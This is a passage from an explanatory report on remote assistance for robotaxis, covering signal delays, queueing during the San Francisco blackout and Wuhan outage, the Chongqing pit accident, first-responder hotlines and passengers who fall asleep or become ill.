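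The companies gave these figures for the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and its remote staff:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case, where given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | |
| Nuro | 200 ms | |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | |
| Zoox | | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. This is a significant gap for Tesla, because it is the only one of the seven that lets staff drive its cars remotely at more than a crawl. Its operators may do so only after every other remedy has failed. They can take over only if the car is stopped or moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a much narrower tool. An Event Response agent can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, to get it from a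 fast lane onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training.

Tesla justifies remote driving by saying it can get a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. Navarro's car, for example, needed to move perhaps 100 metres, which takes 22 seconds at 10 mph and nearly two minutes at 2 mph.

None of the seven companies would say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo and Tesla called the figures trade secrets, and Nuro added that such details could expose security weaknesses. May Mobility argued that companies count these events differently, so comparisons would be misleading. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not a useful measure of its driving system, because most requests resolve themselves and the rate per mile is falling.

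Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that companies have an incentive to withhold the figures because they would show how limited the companies' systems are. She made the remarks to *Wired*, as reported by Futurism. Markey's office argues that the public cannot judge claims of autonomy without the figures.

The companies' concern about comparisons is reasonable. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The drop may reflect great progress, but a share can fall without the total falling. Still, Waymo could avoid the problem it describes by publishing both the number of requests and the number that a person answered. Passengers would find it more useful to know how long the slowest few per cent of requests take, and a competitor could probably learn little about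 the driving software from that figure.

### Why advice tolerates delay

A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 11.1 metres every second. If a picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach a remote driver, the car is already 2.8 metres further on when the driver sees it. If the driver then needs 1.5 seconds to react, the total comes to about 19 metres. The command also has to travel back:

*distance = speed × (picture delay + reaction time + command delay)*

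If the return signal takes another 250 milliseconds, the car travels about 22 metres before it responds. With a driver in the car who had the same reaction time, it would have travelled about 17. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a delay of 250 milliseconds adds only about 1.1 metres. Tesla's actual delay may be longer or shorter, but the calculation shows why a company that allows remote driving would keep the speed low.

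Delay also makes steering harder. If the car drifts right, a remote driver steers left until the picture shows it pointing straight ahead. Because the picture lags, the car has by then turned too far left, and the driver has to correct again. The Markey report cites 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The report found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance.

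An assistant who tells the car that cones close the left lane does not face this problem, because the lane will still be closed in ten seconds and probably in an hour. Meanwhile, the car steers and brakes itself using sensor data that has not been delayed by transmission overseas. Advice only needs to stay true for longer than it takes to arrive, so the extra 100 milliseconds to the Philippines hardly matters when the whole exchange takes several seconds, and Markey's office probably gives it too much weight. A car moving at 40 km/h covers 56 metres in five seconds, but Motional's vehicles usually wait for advice while stationary or at very low speed.

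Some answers from remote staff go out of date quickly, because a traffic light or a school bus's stop sign can change within seconds. Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* describes a remote assistant in San Francisco who told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap with a vehicle crossing on green, but nobody was seriously injured. The Markey report cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information. Delay may have contributed to these errors, but the assistants may equally have misread the scene. Markey's office asks whether the assistant in the school bus case saw an outdated picture and whether they held an American licence, but answers neither question.

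Another reason these two cases are more worrying is that a driving system has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer if it is unsure whether a sign applies or what colour a light is. Every company assured Markey that its system would ignore unsafe advice. That is believable when the danger is a cyclist whom the sensors can detect, but less so when the system has asked about something it cannot work out for itself.

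Waymo tests its remote agents on each type of request before they handle live ones, and takes them off duty for retraining after a mistake. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance. But Waymo also measures how quickly agents handle requests, which could encourage them to answer before checking whether the traffic light has changed.

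Koopman concludes that a remote assistant who can send a car through a red light is sharing in the driving, whatever the job title. Under the definitions Shi and colleagues propose, the assistant only supplies information and the car drives itself. Both descriptions can be right, because Shi and colleagues consider who operates the controls, while Koopman considers whose mistake can cause a crash.

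### Trouble that the car does not detect

Koopman's main objection to help on request is that the driving system must first detect that it is in a situation it cannot handle, respond without making things worse, and contact a human in time. Systems based on machine learning can be overconfident in situations unlike those in their training data. Koopman's examples include fresh concrete, which has caused problems for the cars of two robotaxi companies. A system that mistakes wet concrete for road will not request help, so the remote staff are not alerted.

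He adds that even a prompt request may come too late. Someone who suddenly has to make sense of a chaotic scene might need 45 seconds or a minute, and poor night-time video or missing sound would make it harder. So remote staff may be able to help reliably only once the car has reached a stable state.

Waymo's driving system sometimes requests advice from remote assistants even when it could confidently continue without it. This catches some mistakes, but only in situations that the system has already marked as ambiguous. Waymo says its assistants do not watch for trouble, and it rejects comparisons with aircraft dispatchers, who follow each flight throughout. Tesla's operators cannot view a car whenever they like, because the company's software controls when they connect.

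The obvious alternative is to have people watch every car. With one person for every ten cars, Waymo would need 300 people on duty instead of 70, and each would be watching ten mostly uneventful streets. Tesla appeared to have gone further in January 2026. According to Futurism, which cites the news site Electrek, staff followed its robotaxis in other cars for the whole trip. Each trip then still needs a driver, so this can hardly be more than a temporary measure.

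Watching would also help much more with slow failures than with sudden ones. If a car circles a car park for five minutes, a remote observer has plenty of time to intervene, though software that raises an alarm after the second lap would probably work just as well. The observer would have too little time to stop a car travelling at 40 km/h that is two seconds from an obstacle, because receiving the picture, reacting and sending a command takes roughly two seconds.

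Koopman identifies a real weakness but does not show how common these failures are. Waymo claimed in its letter to Markey that its cars had 90% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles, and that figure should include any such crashes that followed undetected problems. So cars that get help only on request may still crash less often than human drivers, even though no remote assistant hears about their worst failures beforehand.

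### The pit in Chongqing

In August 2025 an Apollo Go car carrying one woman fell into a construction pit in the Yongchuan district of Chongqing, in south-western China. The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* gives the depth as three metres and the date as 6 August, but a post from Shanghai Daily gives the date as 7 August. Bystanders lowered a wooden ladder, and the passenger climbed out unharmed. Baidu, which runs Apollo Go, said that safety was its "top priority" and that the fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without an accident for which it was liable.

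A shop owner said the site had barriers and warning signs, according to TimesLIVE's *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China* (2025). Reuters confirmed where the videos were filmed but could not establish how the robotaxi got past the barriers.

The accident looks like a clear example of Koopman's problem, since a driving system that had recognised a three-metre hole would presumably have stopped. Without an investigation report, however, it cannot confirm Koopman's argument. Someone may have moved a barrier, or a remote assistant may have given bad advice. The car may also have detected the pit but been unable to stop because its brakes failed, which would be a different kind of failure.

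The passenger may have had only a few seconds to warn the car. Suppose it was travelling at 30 km/h and she noticed the pit from 30 metres away. The car would have reached the edge in 3.6 seconds. If it braked hard, at 8 m/s², it would need about 4 metres to stop, leaving her roughly three seconds to recognise the danger, find a control and press it. If it braked gently, at 2 m/s², it would need 17 metres, leaving her about one and a half seconds. Calling staff would not have helped, because even an answer within ten seconds would have come after the fall. In 60 seconds, Waymo's typical limit, a car at that speed travels half a kilometre.

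All this assumes that she was looking at the road. The Standard reports that she was "confused" about how the car had ended up in the hole, which suggests she may not have seen it coming. Nobody would expect a taxi passenger to watch for holes. In the few seconds before the fall, only the driving system could realistically have prevented it.

### The ambulance in Austin

The Waymo that blocked an ambulance after the shooting in Austin in March 2026 posed a different problem because the car was in no obvious danger. It is unclear whether it had requested help. If the driving system had not detected that it was in the way, it had no question to send, and Koopman's argument applies to the harm the car was causing others as well as to danger to the car.

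This time a police officer at the scene noticed the problem and moved the car, so the driving system did not need to recognise the emergency. Under Waymo's safety plan, Event Response agents can authorise an officer to switch a car to manual mode and drive it.

A passenger does not have this option. Waymo tells riders not to touch the steering wheel or other driving controls, which is sensible, since some riders are drunk and others cannot drive. A passenger whose car was blocking an ambulance could call rider support or press an on-screen prompt for urgent help, a recent addition in the January 2026 plan. The support agent could pass the problem to Event Response, which could send the driving system a suggested path. If the call took 60 seconds to answer and the explanation took another 15, more than a minute would pass before anyone began to look for a way out. An ambulance crew might be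 able to wait that long, but an officer with access to the car could be quicker.

### What a passenger's warning can change

A passenger's warning can reach a driving system through the car's controls or through staff. The controls are fast, but passengers can use them only to make requests. For example, a Waymo passenger can ask the car to pull over or, after reaching the drop-off point, to pull ahead to the next suitable place, but has no button for reporting wet concrete. Passengers can tell staff anything, but this route is slow and may involve a handover between teams.

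Staff also differ in what they can do with a passenger's message. Waymo told Markey that its remote assistants give advice only when the driving system requests it. Rider support can stop the car by ending the trip after a warning, but correcting how the system interprets the road is harder if the system has not requested advice about it. Motional's assistants can do a little more. In unusual situations, such as an emergency scene, they can direct the car to move or to stop safely, although they cannot hear a passenger who might have alerted them. Tesla's operators can both hear passengers and command the car, so in principle they can respond most directly to a passenger's warning by changing how the car drives.

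Passengers' warnings will often be wrong. Someone who is new to robotaxis may think the car has missed a pedestrian that it detected long ago, and a driving system that braked whenever a passenger was alarmed would be dangerous. Having staff check each warning would filter out most of these false alarms, and it need not take many people. Waymo reported about 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. If passengers gave a warning on 1% of them and each took two minutes to check, the work would come to about 133 hours a week, or less than one person on duty around the clock. At 10%, it would take an average of about eight people on duty at a time. Ordinary demand would be manageable, but a surge of warnings within the same hour might not be.

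## What happens when nobody answers?

Remote staff can look after a large fleet because its cars seldom need help at the same time. But in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, a great many cars did. They stopped in the road, and the people who should have helped were slow to answer or arrive.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later.

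Waymo designs its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Occasionally, though, a car requests confirmation from remote staff before it crosses. Waymo said the following Tuesday that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that the outage had caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. Late answers added to the congestion. The company had introduced the confirmation step in its early days and was still adapting it to a fleet that had grown to more than 2,500 cars in five parts of the country.

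Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026) reports that people had to move more than 60 of the cars, some of which had been blocking first responders. *First Responders Say Waymo’s Confusion With Emergency Vehicles Is Getting Worse*, from the motoring site Guessing Headlights, reports that the outage stranded more than 1,000 Waymos and that calls about stuck cars flooded the emergency lines. It says many of the cars eventually recovered, while emergency services removed about 60. The 1,000 figure is much less certain than the 60 because the site does not explain how long a car had to stand still to count as stranded.

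Sixty immovable cars in 7,000 junction crossings is roughly one per hundred. That is fairly good driving for a blackout, and human drivers handle dark signals badly too. But human drivers who hesitate at a junction eventually go, so nobody has to send a crew to move them.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Wuhan traffic police began receiving reports of stationary Apollo Go cars at about 8:57 on a Tuesday evening, according to Zhang, a reporter for the Chinese news service ECNS. The cars had stopped on major roads and elevated highways, and other drivers had to steer around them. A traffic officer said in a video cited by The Standard that at least 100 cars had stopped. The authorities sent people to work with Apollo Go's staff. Early the next morning, the police announced that all the passengers were out of the cars, that nobody was hurt, and that preliminary evidence suggested a system failure.

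One passenger told the Chinese outlet Red Star News that the car moved a little jerkily at first that evening, then turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen said that the driving system had a fault and staff should arrive in about five minutes, and told the passenger to stay inside with the seat belt fastened. Ten minutes later nobody had come. The passenger pressed the SOS button on the ceiling, and an agent answered within ten to twenty seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, said that staff were on their way, and offered a refund and the chance to get out before they arrived. The passenger opened the door with its button and walked off. The interview appears in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the service's return. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* seems to tell the same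 story.

This passenger reached staff almost at once, but the agent could do nothing about the car. The passenger spent the ten minutes waiting for the crew that the screen had announced.

*消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes another passenger who pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time. The passenger got through to customer service only after more than 20 calls, and rescue staff still took a long time to arrive. Kim (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*, an article in a Korean trade newspaper, also reports that the emergency call function did not work properly in some cars.

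Some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours, according to local media cited by The Standard. They may have stayed inside because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, with vehicles passing on both sides, the Los Angeles Times reports. Some called the police instead of the company.

Accounts of the doors appear to conflict. Zhang writes that the failure trapped passengers, while the traffic officer said the doors could be opened. None of these reports describes a door that would not open, so "trapped" may refer to the traffic. The rescues mentioned by the Los Angeles Times fit that reading, since someone on an elevated road may need rescuing even from an unlocked car. Kim reports that some stationary cars were hit from behind, but gives no number or place. The police announcement, as Zhang reports it, covers injuries but not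 collisions. Both accounts can be true, because a car can be hit from behind without anyone getting hurt.

### Four months off the road, and no published cause

Apollo Go stopped taking bookings across Wuhan the next day. In April the Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and called for an industry-wide safety review. According to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg story that relies on unnamed sources, the review ended in late June and some cities then gradually resumed issuing licences. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

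From early July, Wuhan residents posted videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside. By early August people could book rides again in three outlying districts. FintecDaily reports that riders in one district completed trips normally, but in another the app accepted orders and then found no car for a long time.

On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the city would publish the results of its investigation. The Straits Times reported in late July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed why passengers were stranded in March, and FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu still had not done so. Apollo Go's risk notice, updated on 18 August, lists network faults, communication failures, hacking and power failures as known risks, and treats a booking as acceptance of them.

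The three explanations given have different implications for passengers. The police blamed an unspecified system failure, the agent on the phone blamed the network, and the ifeng report refers to a fault in the company's cloud system, the central computers the cars communicate with. If the mobile network had failed, the cars would have lost contact with staff and many emergency calls would have failed. If only the central computers had failed, calls would have gone through until all the agents were busy.

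The passengers' accounts fit the second case slightly better, because one person reached an agent within seconds and another got through after many attempts. Two accounts are weak evidence, though, and the failure may have affected different parts of the city differently. An industry insider quoted by the Shanghai outlet The Paper thought the cars had probably encountered something unexpected and stopped as a precaution. This would explain why they stopped, but not what triggered the stops.

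### How a queue gets out of hand

San Francisco's trouble came from a queue, and some of Wuhan's probably did too. A small example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Its numbers are invented because the companies would not give the real ones to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Suppose that five assistants answer questions from a fleet and that each answer takes 30 seconds on average. Together they can clear ten requests a minute. On an ordinary day, six requests arrive each minute, so the average number of busy assistants is

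*a = 6 requests per minute × 0.5 minutes per request = 3*

Two of the five are free on average, but some requests still have to wait, because they arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. The Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out how many, for telephone exchanges. His formula, now called Erlang C, gives the chance that a new request finds all *n* assistants busy:

*C = B ÷ (A + B)*

*A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!*

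*B = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)*

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 5! is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 120. *A* adds up the weights of the situations in which at least one assistant is free, and *B* is the weight of those in which none is. With *a* = 3 and *n* = 5, *A* is 16.4 and *B* is 5.1, so *C* is 0.24. About 24% of requests have to wait. The mean wait over all requests, including those that get an immediate answer, is

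*mean wait = C × 30 seconds ÷ (n − a) = about 3.5 seconds*

A car at a junction would hardly notice that. But the wait grows much faster than the demand:

| Requests per minute | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | 3.5 seconds |
| 9 | 76% | 46 seconds |
| 30 | Almost all | Two minutes longer for each minute that the surge lasts |

At 30 requests a minute the formula no longer applies, because the work would keep 15 assistants busy and there are only five. The five clear ten requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 vehicles are waiting, and the last of them will get its answer half an hour later.

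The queue remains after the surge ends. If demand falls straight back to six a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only four a minute and need another 75 minutes to clear it. A car that sends a routine question just after the power comes back would still wait half an hour.

Waymo's real staff was larger. If it had 70 assistants on duty in December, the number it reported two months later, and each request took 30 seconds, they could have handled 140 requests a minute. Even if the cars had asked for confirmation at all 7,000 dark signals, the whole team could have answered them in 50 minutes. So the total number of requests probably does not explain the delays. More likely, the requests came in a short burst, took much longer than 30 seconds because the streets were chaotic, or went only to the assistants who were qualified and not busy with other cities. Each of these problems would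 need a different fix, and Waymo mentioned only the burst in its statement.

### One fault, several queues

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently. For example, one car meeting roadworks does not make another more likely to meet a badly parked lorry. In a blackout, requests are no longer independent, because every car in the affected district meets the same problem within minutes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several seemingly separate things fail together because they depend on something they share.

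The shared cause can also keep help from reaching the vehicles. Mobile phone masts need electricity, and many people use their phones during an emergency. Waymo attributed its delays to the number of requests, not to lost connections, so San Francisco was probably a mild case in this respect. Koopman told Reuters, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem". An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads, cut connections and keep field crews at home, all at once.

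Each stuck car also creates work in several places. The driving system sends a query to a remote assistant, the passenger rings support, other drivers ring the police, and a fire crew that needs the road rings the operator's hotline. People whose calls go unanswered then ring again. If one passenger in each of 50 cars had to ring 20 times, as one did in Wuhan, the phone system would receive 1,000 calls. Meanwhile, the traffic jam behind the cars slows down anyone driving out to fetch them.

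Kim reports that the Chinese technology site 36Kr and local media made a similar point, that stopping may be right for a single car but dozens of cars stopping at once create a hazard for the city's traffic.

### The hotline for police and fire crews

First responders who need a driverless car moved also depend on the operator answering. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, publicly called on the industry to act. It described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances.

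Officials from the cities had told the agency much the same. Patrick Rabbitt, head of San Francisco's fire department, complained that Waymos were now frequently blocking fire stations and said, "Their default is to freeze". An Austin police lieutenant also described cars "freezing up". Both remarks appear in askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a copy of a *Wired* article.

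Evidence about the hotlines themselves is thinner. In a September episode note on its podcast page, the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, claims that the operators' emergency hotlines "often fail", but it gives no figures (autosafety, 2026). Developments Today's *First responders say progress is slipping* reports a wait of 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, and up to three minutes to get connected. These figures need confirmation, because the article is a second-hand summary and gets the location of the Austin shooting wrong. Even a three-minute delay would be serious for an ambulance with a patient on board.

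A bill in the US Congress would give operators 90 days after it becomes law to set up a round-the-clock emergency hotline with a 30-second response standard, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief support the bill. Whether such a standard would have helped in December depends on how regulators measure compliance. If the five assistants in the example were answering the hotline, about 3% of callers on an ordinary day would wait longer than 30 seconds. A 15-minute surge would hardly change the figure for the year, so the company could report excellent compliance even with 300 callers on hold during the surge. A standard for emergencies would have to apply during the emergency, or operators would have to prove in a drill that they can meet it.

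The bill would also let authorities issue "geofence notices" ordering driverless vehicles to stay out of an area for up to 72 hours. Operators would have two minutes to comply. In San Francisco, a quick notice would have kept more cars from driving into the dark districts and adding to the queue. Cars already there would still have had to cross dark junctions to leave. A notice would not have helped in Wuhan, because the cars could not move.

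### Would more staff have been enough?

Missy Cummings, the George Mason professor, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure operators have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In the invented example, the company would need 18 assistants to bring the mean wait at 30 requests a minute back to under four seconds. That is 13 more than it needs on an ordinary day, and they would have to be there when the surge begins. If all 13 arrived 15 minutes into a continuing surge, the team would reduce the backlog by only six requests a minute and would need 50 minutes to clear it.

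Keeping that many people idle is expensive. A company could instead train its other office staff to answer one simple question, such as whether a traffic light is dark, and call on them during a blackout. In San Francisco, this might have removed most of the delay, assuming the requests were that simple. In Wuhan, extra agents could have answered the passenger who called 20 times, explained how to get out, and told the police which cars had people in them. They could not have moved the cars unless staff could work around the fault.

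Cummings and Koopman both want operators to meet further permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The reasoning is sound, because a blackout affects every car in the district, whether there are ten or a thousand. Regulators could ask for a demonstration, such as a simulated blackout handled by the actual night shift.

### Asking less often

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. It announced a fleet-wide update that gives the driving system information about power outages, so that a car at a dark signal can take the wider outage into account and cross "more decisively". In the example, cutting requests by four fifths would bring them from 30 a minute back down to six. This approach needs no extra staff and still works when staff are busy, so it is probably the best remedy for San Francisco.

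Relying less on confirmations from staff carries a risk, since they presumably existed for a reason. A signal may look dark because its lens is dirty or the sun is behind it, and a car that wrongly treats a red light as a four-way stop will pull out in front of traffic that has a green one. Knowing about the power cut reduces this danger but does not remove it, since some signals in a dark district may still be running on batteries. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, though Waymo has not said how many followed a confirmation from staff.

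Fewer questions would not have helped in Wuhan. Nothing in the reports suggests that the cars there had stopped to ask one.

### Working without the link

A car could also have instructions for when no answer comes. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it might wait 20 seconds for confirmation, then either cross as at a four-way stop or, if it is still uncertain, turn off and park in a side street. Either response would have suited San Francisco, where the cars could still drive and lacked only an answer. But all the cars run the same software, so if the rule is wrong for some kind of junction, every car will make the same mistake there instead of stopping.

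Whether the Wuhan cars should have kept driving or stopped depends on the cause of the failure, which has not been published. If the central computers failed while the sensors and brakes were working, a car able to drive on alone could have left the ring road. At 30 km/h, an exit one kilometre ahead is two minutes away, and two minutes of slow driving without supervision seems less risky than two hours in the middle lane. But the screen in at least one car reported a fault in the driving system itself. A car with that fault should not try to reach an exit, and in that case an immediate stop may have been the best choice left.

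Separate networks protect against a different failure. If two mobile networks are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or a little under an hour a year. But if a tenth of each network's downtime comes from power cuts that hit both, both are down at least 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. The second network still helps a great deal, but the shared downtime is about ten times what its owner expects, and it falls in the worst emergencies.

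In San Francisco a second network would probably have changed little, because the requests were arriving and waiting for staff to answer them. In Wuhan it would have helped if the agent was right about the network. But the passenger who needed 20 calls to get through was already using a backup, an ordinary customer service number, because the car's button had failed. A second line helps little if its calls go to the same overloaded staff.

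### Telling passengers the truth, and fetching the cars

The message on the Wuhan screen was presumably written for a single broken-down car. Its five-minute estimate was unrealistic with at least 100 cars stationary across the city, and at least one passenger relied on it and sat still for twice that long. A prepared message needs no connection and no staff, so it is the cheapest of these remedies. It should give an arrival time only if a crew is on its way, and its advice should depend on where the car has stopped. "Stay inside with your seat belt on" is sensible in the middle lane of an elevated road, at least for a while, but a passenger who has stopped in a quiet street may as well get out. The car's map would normally show which situation applies.

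Better messages would not have moved any cars in either city, but they would have saved the first Wuhan passenger ten minutes and perhaps reduced calls to the call centre. On the ring road, they might have included advice to call the police, which some people did anyway.

Field crews are the last resort when nothing else moves the car. FintecDaily gives Apollo Go's operating area in Wuhan as 3,000 square kilometres. A crew that averages 30 km/h can travel 2.5 kilometres in five minutes, so it can cover about 20 square kilometres. To be five minutes from everywhere, the company would need at least 150 crews on duty, before allowing for jams or time spent on each car. If 20 crews each spent 20 minutes per car, including the drive, they would need an hour and 40 minutes to attend to 100 cars. These crew figures are hypothetical, but the result is close to the nearly two hours that some passengers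 reported. Going first to occupied cars in moving traffic would shorten the longest and most dangerous waits at no extra cost, provided the company still knows which cars are occupied and where they are.

In San Francisco, crews and emergency workers could move the cars because a Waymo has a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla's Cybercab has neither. Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*, drawing on NBC News, reports that first responders have to use the car's touchscreen to move it. Austin fire captain Matthew McElearney listed ways this could go wrong, including gloved or sweaty hands, a cracked screen and a loss of power. If the screen does not work, responders have to call Tesla and hold up a badge or other identification to a camera on the side of the car before anyone will help. Jalopnik knew of no case in which a Cybercab had obstructed an emergency.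 But in a blackout like San Francisco's, responders moving 60 Cybercabs would need a working touchscreen or an answered call for each one.

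## What if the passenger cannot speak, hear or respond?

Unlike the passengers in Wuhan, some passengers cannot try to call for help, even when the line works and a staff member is free. They may be asleep, drunk or unconscious, or unable to hear the voice from the speakers or understand its language.

For a message to be useful, the passenger has to notice it, understand it, reply and act on it. Different passengers tend to get stuck at different steps:

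| Passenger | Step that usually fails first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asleep | Noticing | Does not hear staff calling at the destination |
| Drunk | Understanding or acting | Agrees to get out, then falls asleep again |
| Suddenly ill | Replying, or noticing if unconscious | Hears the question during a stroke but cannot form an answer |
| Deaf | Noticing | Misses a spoken warning while looking out of the window |
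| Blind | Noticing what is on the screen, or acting | Hears "leave the car" but does not know which side the traffic is on |
| Unable to speak | Replying | Understands the agent but cannot answer on a voice line |
| Child | Acting | Understands the instruction but cannot judge whether it is safe to get out |
| Speaker of another language | Understanding | Answers "yes" to a question about injuries without having followed it |

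When staff ask a question and hear no reply, they often cannot tell from sound alone whether the passenger is deaf and perfectly well or has just had a cardiac arrest.

### Sleeping riders

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo during a six-minute ride home in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers and called 911 when he didn't stir, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK.

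When a passenger doesn't respond, a taxi driver can shake them by the shoulder, but remote staff can only talk through the speakers and look through the cabin camera. If they get no response, company rules often require them to call 911. Such calls were already happening when Cruise, a company backed by General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes a letter in which city agencies told the state regulator about three of them within a couple of months.

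Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service. Police and firefighters call them "sleepers". Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, but San Francisco has not released a figure, and robotaxi companies don't publish theirs.

Patterson said about 3% of such calls end with someone going to hospital. At that rate, about three of Austin's 99 calls would have ended that way. But if the remote assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack, which takes crews away from other work.

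The low percentage does not mean that staff should call less often. There are about 32 calls without a hospital trip for each call with one:

*97% ÷ 3% ≈ 32*

So calling every time is worthwhile if missing a passenger who needs hospital is more than 32 times as bad as sending a crew for nothing. Missing a heart attack is surely that much worse, unless the needless trip leaves the crew too far away to reach someone else who is having one. The 3% is also only a rough measure of need, because some of those passengers may have gone to hospital as a precaution, while a crew may have helped others on the spot, for example by turning a drunk passenger on their side to stop them choking.

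The city bears much of the cost of an unnecessary call, while a missed emergency could be very expensive for the company, so the company has little reason to limit its calls. In the Los Angeles Times article by Bloomberg reporters, the University of South Carolina law professor Bryant Walker Smith says that companies lose much of their incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility. A city could charge for each unnecessary call, but staff trying to avoid the charge might then wait too long to call when a passenger is dying.

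Kasendar's case also suggests that the procedure can be slow, although it is unclear how much of the hour passed before staff first tried to wake him. If his heart had stopped, he would have needed help within minutes. Staff had no obvious reason to check on him during the trip. A passenger who loses consciousness five minutes into a half-hour ride can look asleep, and the car may drive on for another 25 minutes.

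### What a better check would have to achieve

Suppose that a car had a sensor that could detect breathing. At the Austin rate, 30 of every 1,000 unresponsive passengers need to go to hospital. Suppose also that the sensor correctly clears 90% of the others but wrongly clears 5% of those who need hospital. These accuracy figures are invented, but they show what is at stake:

| | Sensor raises an alarm | Sensor gives the all-clear |
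|---|---|---|
| 970 who do not need hospital | 97 | 873 |
| 30 who need hospital | 28 or 29 | 1 or 2 |

Crews would answer about 126 of every 1,000 calls instead of all of them, and almost a quarter of those 126 would involve someone who needed to go to hospital. But one or two ill passengers per 1,000 calls would be left in the car. In Austin, with about 130 calls a year, an ill passenger would be left roughly once every five years. Across 20 similar cities, it would happen about four times a year.

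A sensor that measures only breathing probably has a miss rate above 5%, because people with a stroke, dangerously low blood sugar or a drug overdose may keep breathing, at least for a while. So an all-clear should reduce the response instead of cancelling it. If the assistant could report that the passenger was breathing normally, the city might send one person to knock on the window instead of a crew equipped for a heart attack.

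It would take a long time to show that such a sensor was good enough. If it makes no mistakes with *n* ill passengers, there is a standard rule of thumb for the miss rate that the evidence can rule out:

*highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n* (with 95% confidence)

Showing that the sensor misses fewer than 1% of ill passengers would require testing it on 300 of them. At the Austin rate, that would take about 10,000 sleeper calls. Austin and San Francisco together have about 380 a year, so reaching that number would take 26 years. Companies would have to pool data from many cities or test the sensor on hospital patients.

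A better rule for when to call 911 could help sooner. A healthy sleeper can usually be woken, so staff could turn up the cabin lights, play a loud alarm and ring the passenger's phone before calling 911. If this woke three quarters of the sleepers within two minutes, Austin's 96 unnecessary calls would fall to 24. The three ill passengers would wait two minutes longer, which is a serious delay for someone whose heart has stopped. Staff should skip these steps if the passenger looks ill on camera, and the two minutes should start when the car arrives, not when an agent becomes free. Operators may already do some of this.

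Loud alarms will work less well on drunk passengers, and many of the passengers who fall asleep late at night are probably drunk. Waymo's safety plan includes a photograph of one of its cars at a Mothers Against Drunk Driving event, with a decal encouraging people to "designate a driver". Since Waymo presents its cars as a safe way home from the bar, it should expect some passengers to pass out in them.

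### Medical emergencies

Waymo's rider support staff help with a medical emergency if the passenger alerts them through the screen or app, or if they observe it themselves. A passenger can also call 911 directly. But a passenger who has collapsed can't alert staff or call 911, so getting help depends on someone noticing.

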